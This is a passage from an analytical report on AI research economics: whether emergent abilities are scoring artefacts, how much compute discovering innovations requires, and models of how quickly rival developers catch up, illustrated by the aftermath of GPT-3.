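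Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly with size. If only a perfect answer counts and the answer has L tokens, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The addition results fit this well. If a sum has three digits and errors are independent, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits correct. That is steady improvement, given that the last step in size is much the largest.

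Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. (A model that is right once in a thousand times will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.) They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give all or nothing for each answer.

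They add that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that some reported ones merely seem to be mirages.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced, because counting wrong tokens can be far too lenient in arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look modest.

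Du and colleagues object to another of the smooth measures, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of the first option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model looks much better, although neither has learned anything about the questions. The score can therefore improve smoothly while a model still lacks the ability being tested. Du and colleagues also found that the jumps on MMLU and a similar Chinese test remained when they used continuous measures, including the Brier score.

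The survey cites evidence both for and against sudden jumps in ability. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models abruptly began to learn the facts at a certain size, even by a continuous measure of error. But Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models on twelve common tests and found no sharp jump on any. Some abilities probably appear suddenly, but far fewer than the original lists suggested.

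The claim that ideas needed more compute before they worked is consistent with either side of this dispute. Step-by-step prompting made small models give fewer correct answers and large models give more, and users want correct answers. Whether the change was abrupt matters more for prediction. If the underlying skill improves smoothly, a developer who measures it in small models can estimate when a method will start to work and prepare for it.

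Chance may matter too. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, with different random starting values, on simple tasks such as counting. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but near the threshold some runs clearly succeeded and others clearly failed, with few in between. If large models behave the same way, two developers with equal compute could test the same idea near its threshold and reach opposite conclusions.

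## How much compute does it take to discover an idea?

Most of the ideas behind today's language models could be discovered without training large models. The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the models in their 2017 paper. Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a million times as much, to train the largest version of Llama 3, a transformer released in 2024. But if a method makes small models worse and large ones better, only a developer who can train large models will find that out.

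Discovering, validating and profiting from an idea take different amounts of compute. Discovering it requires trying it and seeing that it beats the alternative in a small model. Validating it requires showing that the advantage holds in much larger models. Profiting from it requires training a frontier model and running it for customers.

### The experiments behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, wanted to know whether governments could slow progress in algorithms by capping compute. The study covers 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Meta used them in Llama 3, or the Chinese company DeepSeek used them in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for every model in the original paper, including comparison runs. Barnett also recorded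 how fast the hardware was, because some ideas need many chips at once but only briefly. Some examples:

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Hardware speed (10¹² operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into pieces) | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO (divides a model's training data structures among chips) | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
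| FlashAttention (computes attention with less memory) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | not given |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | not given |

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used one machine with eight GPUs. At full speed, that machine could have done all the paper's training in five and a half days. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could do it in 28 hours, and renting the chip would cost less than $100.

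Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these only change how chips divide up the work. The result is mathematically the same, so a few passes through the network are enough to test them, but the test still needs many chips. The hardware for ZeRO was about as fast as 50 H100s, and the hardware for another such method was about as fast as 480.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. These are mostly the older innovations. Seven of the eight 2024 innovations in Barnett's list took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, dozens of times more than GPT-2. The hardware result is less certain because Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 innovations, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10²² FLOP.

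Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. Some of the growth may just mean that they used whatever chips they had, since papers whose experiments ran on faster hardware also tend to report more FLOP. Training compute for notable models grew faster still, about 4.1-fold a year, so the compute used to find an idea fell relative to the compute used to train a large model.

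### What the papers leave out

Barnett's totals are a lower limit on the compute researchers used, because they leave out failed and preliminary experiments, the earlier work an innovation builds on, and later papers that test it in bigger models. They also leave out innovations that closed laboratories such as OpenAI keep to themselves, and everything that happens after pretraining. But an idea could require less compute than these totals, because researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

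*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) analysed 3,534 training runs that the French laboratory Kyutai logged while developing Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. Final training took less than 4% of the compute. Early experiments with alternative designs took 25%, and failed runs and debugging took almost 14%. Moshi's main model, which had a new design, took about 40 times as much compute in total as its final training did. For the ordinary language model that Kyutai built it on, the ratio was only 6.5. New designs seem to need more compute for development relative to final training, although this was a single project by a new laboratory.

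The other project is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that development took 82% of the project's chip-hours (6.85 million of 8.34 million), compared with about half for earlier models. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours for pretraining and more than 90% for the later stages, each of which needed its own experiments.

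A rough correction is to multiply all of Barnett's figures by 40. This overestimates the compute needed, because Barnett already counts the comparison runs that papers report. Even with this overestimate, finding the transformer would have taken 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3. About a third of the 36 innovations would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, rather than half.

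Companies also spend most of their R&D compute budget on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates are uncertain. MiniMax's share, for example, could be as low as 12.2% if one family of video models is excluded. Experiments also keep chips less busy than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

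Such budgets are weak evidence that any one idea needs a lot of compute. OpenAI's other $4.5 billion paid for tests of many ideas, tests of the same idea at several scales, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Epoch AI also counts "derisking runs", the trial runs that prepare for a final one, as experiments. Much of this money went to validating ideas that somebody had already found.

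### Did the big companies need their compute?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies with the most compute are also better placed to find ideas. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Industry also produced 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list. But according to a footnote in the Epoch AI essay, these companies may not have needed so much compute to come up with their ideas. For the transformer, Google's researchers used eight chips, far fewer than the company owned. Companies with a lot of compute can also pay researchers more. The essay puts junior researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice those at DeepSeek, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from the researchers these companies can hire.

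Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that research does not need the largest computers. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he equated to about two of today's. Barnett counts only eight for the transformer paper. Sutskever said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough compute for very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. He thinks that companies now have enough compute to prove an idea, though more helps to build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach.

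Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it because it kept working at larger sizes. A company with 50 ideas and few chips, he said, might not be able to tell which one was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but said that his present company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute for research after raising $3 billion. Its larger rivals, he argued, use much of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments.

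Sutskever has a stake in this argument, and his examples are all ideas that worked. If one idea in 50 works and every test uses the same amount of compute, finding it takes 50 times the compute that the winning paper reports. His count of chips also leaves out time, which for AlexNet was about a year. Still, the argument is convincing for finding ideas. Patel's objection is about validating them, and on that point Sutskever's own account of the 1990s supports Patel.

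### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

Researchers who choose their experiments well may need fewer of them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far labour can replace compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises the cost of a given amount of research will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ percent. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

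Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for this:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is effective research, K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit each of compute and labour. If it increases its labour a hundredfold without adding compute, R rises 30-fold when σ is 2, but less than twofold when σ is 0.5.

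Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two opposite answers:

- When they measured research compute in raw operations, σ came out at 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies behave like this when compute can replace labour.
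- When they measured it in experiments of nearly frontier size, σ came out at −0.10. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, but the share of spending on compute still rose, as if companies could not do without the experiments. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

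The disagreement is about whether experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. Raw compute is the right measure if tests of a fixed size stay informative. But if a useful test must always be, for example, a thousandth of the size of the frontier model, the right measure is the number of such tests. Some ideas have gains that depend on scale, which is a reason to expect that experiments must grow, at least for some research.

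The data are too poor to settle whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare. The real ratio can change a lot. At the Allen Institute, development compute went from about equal to final compute to 4.6 times as much within a few model generations. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which would make compute and labour complements.

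Newer work has not produced a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". It proposes that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) interprets the existing estimates as ranging from perfect complements to substitutes. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 from another economic model and does not account for shortages of compute for experiments.

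AI models have started to do some of the research work, so a developer with more chips can now get more of that work done as well as run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used by models writing code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Many finders, few users

When an idea takes little compute to discover, a shortage of chips does little to stop a rival from discovering it too. Thousands of groups could have afforded the transformer experiments in 2017. Seven of Barnett's 36 innovations came from universities, including FlashAttention and the AdamW optimiser. Low compute requirements make it easier to meet Merton's condition that enough people be looking.

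Far fewer groups have enough compute to use an idea fully than to discover it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A university that invents a better way to train language models can publish the method, but it can't use the method to build the best language model. This difference favours the claim that compute determines who leads.

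The compute needed to validate an idea falls in between. An outsider may find an idea but be unable to show that it works in large models. The idea can then go untested at that scale, as convolutional networks did, until a developer with more compute tries it. How long that takes depends on how soon someone with enough chips reads the paper and believes it.

Cheaper discoveries are also becoming more expensive. If Barnett's trend continues, the median innovation that needs more than negligible compute will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. On rented H100s at 2026 prices, the experiments in the paper would cost $1–2 million, and the whole project would cost $40–80 million if it took 40 times as much compute, as Moshi's main model did.

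## Why would rivals with similar compute arrive at about the same time?

A developer with enough compute to test an idea still has to think of it or hear about it. A rival can therefore arrive later than the leader because it got the compute later, found the idea later, or both. The model of these two delays below is original to this report. It is very simple, and is mainly useful for showing what has to be true for rivals to arrive within months of each other.

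### Waiting for compute

Suppose an idea has threshold compute C*, and the largest training run each developer can afford grows G-fold a year. The leader reaches C* today. A rival with r times less compute can afford C*/r today and C*/r × G^t after t years, so it reaches the threshold when G^t = r. Solving for t gives

compute wait = ln r / ln G years

Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with half the leader's compute is about 6 months behind, and one with a tenth is about 20 months behind.

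The current rate for frontier language models is higher, at 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4- to 6-fold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But growth may slow, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's total, but Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once they hold a much larger share of that total. Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Slower growth would make leads longer, because a rival would need more time to close the same proportional gap.

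The threshold itself falls as methods improve. If better methods cut it H-fold a year and reach everyone at once, then

compute wait = ln r / ln(G × H) years

With H = 3, the waits shrink by a third or more:

| Yearly growth in compute | Twofold gap | Tenfold gap | Twofold gap, shared methods | Tenfold gap, shared methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 30 months | 4 months | 14 months |
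| 4.1-fold | 6 months | 20 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| 5-fold | 5 months | 17 months | 3 months | 10 months |

The value of 3 is rough. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the wider interval implies that a rival with a tenth of the compute would be 8 to 14 months behind.

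It is also doubtful that the improvement reaches everyone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets drove much of the measured progress in algorithms. If they drove all of it, a rival would get the improvement only by reaching the leader's compute, and the waits would go back to 6 and 20 months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how small developers catch up, also assumes that everyone shares gains in efficiency. It acknowledges that companies may keep some gains to themselves, which would slow the others down, but argues that the others still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

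Knowledge also takes time to spread. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind when the leader stops. In one case, where knowledge from the leader supplies 61% of the follower's progress at the start, catching up takes 9.1 months. This is longer than the original lag because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it has to make the remaining progress through its own research, which depends on its compute.

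### Catching up with a capability but not with the leader

The formula gives the time a rival needs to match one capability, and the leader will have advanced further by then. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which helps the largest investor too.

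Suppose three developers have fixed budgets of 100, 10 and 1, and that one unit of money buys one unit of effective compute today and three times as much each year. The largest developer can reach a capability that needs 300 units of compute after one year, the second after 3.1 years and the smallest after 5.2 years. By the time the second developer reaches it, the largest can train a model with 3,000 units, so the capability has spread but the largest developer still has ten times as much effective compute as the second.

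In practice, Pilz and colleagues point out, the largest investors have raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. When the two growth rates differ, G in the formula is the rival's. If the leader's compute grows 5-fold a year and the rival's only 2.5-fold, r doubles every year. A rival that starts with half the leader's compute is 9 months behind at first and 18 months behind a year later.

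A leader can also lose its advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, even if no rival outspends it. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute barely improves their accuracy, and smaller developers reach the same level. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead only where better performance is still worth having.

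### Searching for the idea

When rivals have equal compute, r is 1 and the compute wait is zero, so any gap between their arrival times comes from the search. Economic models of patent races often give each firm a constant chance of discovery per unit of time. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), for instance, the probability that a firm has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−ρt), where the rate ρ rises with the firm's investment.

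Now let N developers have enough compute, and let each find the idea at the same rate λ. When the first one succeeds, N − 1 are still searching. Because the rate is constant, their past failures bring them no closer to success, and each still has an average of 1/λ to go. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in the next short interval is the sum of their separate chances, so

expected gap between first and second = 1/((N − 1)λ)

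If five developers each need two years on average, λ is 0.5 per year and the expected gap between the first and second is 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5 years, or 6 months. There is a 39% chance that the second developer arrives within three months of the first, and a 14% chance that it arrives more than a year later.

A particular rival may be far behind the leader even when the gap between first and second is short. In this example, the expected gaps after the second arrival are 8 months, one year and two years, so the last developer arrives on average more than four years after the first. The leader's expected lead over a rival chosen in advance is two years, however many others are searching. Adding developers makes an early first arrival more likely, but it doesn't speed up any given rival.

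These rates are very high compared with most of science. Clancy estimates from several fields that about 2–3% of papers have an independent duplicate. If that is the chance per year that somebody else makes the same discovery, the expected gap is 33 to 50 years. Clancy also uses an illustrative 10% a year for important ideas, which gives an expected gap of ten years. For the five developers, the rate would have to be two discoveries a year, 20 times that 10% rate.

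Such a rate is conceivable only for ideas that many people can see are promising in advance. Clancy describes a study of structural biology, where researchers can predict fairly well which proteins will matter. The most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Developers should therefore converge much more closely on an obvious next step, such as training a larger model, than on a method whose value nobody foresaw.

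### When the two waits add up

Suppose the leader finds the idea on the day it reaches the compute threshold. If the idea shows some promise in small models, the rival can search for it while waiting for compute, and arrives once it has both. If the idea looks useless below the threshold, the rival can't usefully search until it has the compute, so the search time adds to the wait for compute.

For a compute wait W and an average search of 1/λ, the rival's average delay is W + 1/λ if the waits add up, and W + e^(−λW)/λ if they run in parallel. In months:

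| Compute wait | Average search | Delay in parallel | Delay if they add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 6 | 24 | 24.7 | 30 |
| 20 | 3 | 20.0 | 23 |
| 20 | 24 | 30.4 | 44 |

When searches are short, a rival's delay comes almost entirely from having less compute. When searches take two years, a rival with half the leader's compute would gain little from matching it. Rivals could search for the transformer while waiting for more compute, since small experiments were enough to show that it worked. Step-by-step prompting is closer to a case where the search can start only after the compute arrives, because it made small models worse. If the leader publishes the method, rivals no longer have to search for it and wait only for the compute.

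### Common cause, chance or news?

Rivals can also arrive together without sharing a compute threshold, either by chance or because news of the first success reaches the others. These explanations differ in how λ, the rate at which each developer finds the idea, changes over time. With a shared threshold, λ is close to zero for everyone until enough compute is available, then rises at about the same time for all developers with similar resources. If the cause is chance, λ stays low throughout, and two discoveries occasionally fall close together. If the cause is news, λ rises for the other developers only after the first has succeeded.

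The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued for chance since the 1970s. Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, reasons that if the times made discoveries inevitable, many people should make each one. In fact, discoveries with two independent authors outnumber those with three or more, and discoveries with one author outnumber both together. This is roughly what the Poisson distribution predicts. If an idea has μ independent discoverers on average, the probability that it has exactly k is

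P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

If the number of people who discover each idea follows a Poisson distribution with a mean (μ) of 1, 37% of ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more. Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199* that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the lists of multiple discoveries compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The distribution also implies that more than a third of possible discoveries never happen. A further study, of 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors, found the most support for chance as an explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

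The groups that Li and colleagues found too big for the Poisson distribution appear in citation data and in three other collections, including Merton's and Simonton's. Simonton's result and that of Li and colleagues can both be right, because a few large groups are enough to rule out the distribution as an exact description but hardly affect how well it fits the many small ones. With μ = 1, for example, it predicts three double discoveries for every triple one, but 181,440 double discoveries for every discovery made nine times. The large groups need another explanation, which could be a shared cause or that some ideas attract far more searchers.

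Simonton's counts are also weaker evidence against a shared threshold than they seem, because they measure how many people found an idea, not whether they all had to wait for the same thing. If nobody could find an idea before 2020 because chips were too slow, and many people each had a small, independent chance afterwards, the number of discoverers would still follow a Poisson distribution.

I find Simonton's argument about short gaps more convincing. The average interval between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the 16th century to about two in the 20th. Simonton attributes this to faster communication, since nobody can discover something independently after hearing about it. If news takes two years to spread, historians can't find independent discoveries more than two years apart, however long the second discoverer would have needed. So a list of near-simultaneous discoveries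 doesn't show that rivals usually finish close together. The gap between rivals is easier to study in AI companies, because a company that learns it has lost a race often finishes its own version anyway.

Mathematicians have had the same argument about proofs. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, describes a chance model by Ken Regan. If a famous problem takes 25 years to solve on average, and the community accepts a second proof as independent for up to a year after the first, about 1 in 25 such problems should have two independent solvers. Lipton thought the real share was higher. In the comments, the mathematician Tim Gowers objected that problems get easier as new results give everyone better tools.

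Another comment gives an example of a common cause. In the autumn of 1984, editors received papers from four groups within a few days, all announcing the same new way to tell knots apart. The groups had worked independently, but all drew on a recent discovery by Vaughan Jones. The commenter thought the result could easily have been found in the 1960s. The shared trigger was an idea, so a common cause need not involve compute.

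Just hearing that a problem has been solved can help a rival solve it. Lipton would not have been surprised by twin proofs if the second prover had known only that somebody had solved the problem. Simonton gives the example of the achromatic lens, which focuses light without coloured fringes. Chester Moore Hall invented it around 1728 and kept it secret. John Dollond, who was already working on the problem, eventually heard about the lens, reconstructed it and patented it in 1758.

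Suppose a project costs $10 million and earns $30 million if the idea works. A company that gives the idea a 20% chance expects to lose $4 million, so it stays out. If a rival then succeeds, the company knows that the idea can work and may expect to gain up to $20 million, even though it has learned nothing about the method. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi with the same logic, in which one firm's early success always helps its opponent by showing that the problem is not too hard. In the 2016 paper's own model, firms can choose whether to reveal their success, and knowledge spreads only if someone succeeds soon after the race begins.

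The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When projects start | Order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | When each developer nears the necessary compute, even if no rival has announced anything | Most compute first, with chance deciding among equals |
| Chance | At unrelated times, often years apart | Random, though developers who search harder have better odds |
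| News | Soon after the first success becomes known | Anyone can be first, then whoever can copy fastest |

A rival's start date is better evidence than its release date of whether it was responding to the leader. Suppose a project takes at least nine months, and a rival releases its version four months after the leader's announcement. The rival must have started at least five months before the announcement, so it could have been responding to the leader only if it had heard a leak or rumour. If the rival releases its version 14 months after the announcement, it may have started because of the news, or it may have started late independently. Even a rival that started early may have been influenced by the announcement, because a lab can respond to one by expanding a project from three researchers to a hundred.

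The order of arrival is less informative, since a developer with many chips can reach a threshold early and copy quickly. It is more useful for testing whether chance explains who comes first. In *Optimal Sequential Contests*, a firm's probability of being first is its search rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. A developer that searches twice as fast as each of its four rivals would therefore come first only a third of the time. If the largest developer were first in nine discoveries out of ten, differences in search effort would have to be enormous to explain it.

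### What the model leaves out

Compute grows unevenly. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and at 4.1-fold a year, compute grows 17-fold in that time. If much of that growth comes at once when a new site opens, a developer that is slightly behind on average can be well ahead for some months afterwards.

The model also uses the same λ for every developer, although some have better researchers. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors can attract top researchers and often find improvements first, so differences in talent may add to differences in compute. Talent and private methods can also offset a disadvantage in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61-fold because of developer-specific methods. An advantage of that size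 would more than make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

Developers may also pursue different ideas. If only two of the five are looking for a particular method, the expected gap between first and second is two years instead of six months. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike every year until the war ended. If AI developers stop sharing their research, they may also pursue increasingly different methods, and equal compute would then do less to make them arrive at the same time.

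Finally, the formulas leave out data that only one company holds. Without that data, a rival may never get an idea to work, however many chips it has. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated data could shift the advantage considerably, but add that better algorithms also reduce the amount of data a model needs. A rival might then succeed with a smaller or poorer dataset, but when it did so would depend more on progress in algorithms than on its supply of chips.

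## What did rivals lack after GPT-3 and after the first reasoning models?

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In September 2024 the company announced o1, a model that had learned to work through problems at length before answering. Rivals caught up both times, but much faster with o1. They took seven months to finish a better model than GPT-3 and nearly two years to publish a copy of it. The first imitation of o1 came out after about ten weeks.

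A developer trying to match a new result may lack compute, skilled people, data, knowledge of the method, or the belief that the result is worth the money. After GPT-3, small developers mostly lacked compute, while large ones mostly weren't convinced that such a model was worth the money. After o1, several companies already had nearly everything they needed to build a reasoning model.

### The models that followed GPT-3

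Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, examines GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier researched it in 2022, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. He warns that many of the estimates span a factor of ten.

The study's two main dates are December 2020, when DeepMind finished a better model called Gopher, and May 2022, when Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3. Those are 7 and 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. However, the 7 months run to the end of training and the 23 months to publication, so they exaggerate the difference:

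| Model | Training finished | Paper published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | October 2019 (a rough guess) | May 2020 |
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| OPT-175B | January 2022 | May 2022 |

Gopher finished training about 14 months after GPT-3 did, and OPT-175B finished about 27 months after GPT-3.

Cottier also estimated what GPT-3 and its copy took to make (90% intervals in brackets):

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
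|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final training run cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-3's, largely because Meta used NVIDIA's A100 chips, which can be up to six times more efficient than the V100 chips used to train GPT-3.

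Meta's project took only 78 days, so it must have started about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta could easily have paid $12 million in 2020. The 23 months therefore mostly measure how long it took a company with enough money to want a copy. Meta said it wanted one because outside researchers could not study the closed models.

### Small developers lacked compute

Cottier concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle for most of the followers, and expertise was the second. An average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). Compute also cost about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text for GPT-3. Expertise was a bigger obstacle than salaries suggest, because few engineers knew how to keep a training run going across hundreds of chips, and universities found it hard to hire them.

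EleutherAI, an independent research group, set out to replicate GPT-3 using chips a cloud company lent it for free. In February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with less than a third of GPT-3's compute. The model's main developer thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skills to match GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier found that estimate optimistic because the team never got to try training a model of GPT-3's size.

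A group of Chinese companies and research institutes built PanGu-alpha, which had more parameters than GPT-3 but used only about a sixth of the training compute. Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly worse than GPT-3. Training may have stopped so early because of money, a deadline or a technical fault.

Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that with $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI labs could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022, because the budget left almost no room for error. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, since they could afford failed runs and inefficient training.

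Knowing the details of the method mattered much less than a sevenfold fall in the cost of the final training run. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's design and its training settings, such as the size of the updates. Cottier estimates that publishing all such settings saves someone copying the model about 8% of the compute cost. Public training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks.

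This supports the lead claim for small developers. They could read how GPT-3 worked but could not build it, so a forecast based on their compute would have put them far behind. But OpenAI had already published most of what they needed to know, so this case doesn't show how they would have done against a secretive leader.

### Google and DeepMind lacked conviction

Google and DeepMind, then run separately under the same parent company, had enough chips, engineers and text in 2020 to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they didn't realize how useful such a model would be or how predictable the gains from scaling were. DeepMind finished a better model 7 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Google finished PaLM about 18 months after it.

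Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, so Google and DeepMind could read that more compute would reduce a model's error by a predictable amount. But a lower error at predicting text doesn't by itself show that a model will be worth millions of dollars. Even the GPT-3 paper drew little public attention for about seven weeks, until early users began to post examples of the model writing working software.

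The evidence on whether rivals lacked conviction is mostly testimony. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had already begun to scale up its language models, and that GPT-3 gave the effort an extra push. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that Google clearly had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 first, but might not have made it a priority. She also thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering rather than a surprise, which is some evidence against the idea that it changed minds.

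The claim that compute and data decide who gets there first fits this case poorly. Google probably had more compute than OpenAI but finished well over a year later, so a forecast based on compute would have put the largest developers in the wrong order. Secrecy doesn't explain OpenAI's lead either, at least up to May 2020, because its scaling laws had been public for a few months by then. OpenAI was ahead because it was willing to spend a lot on a result that others doubted.

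### Would someone else have found it soon?

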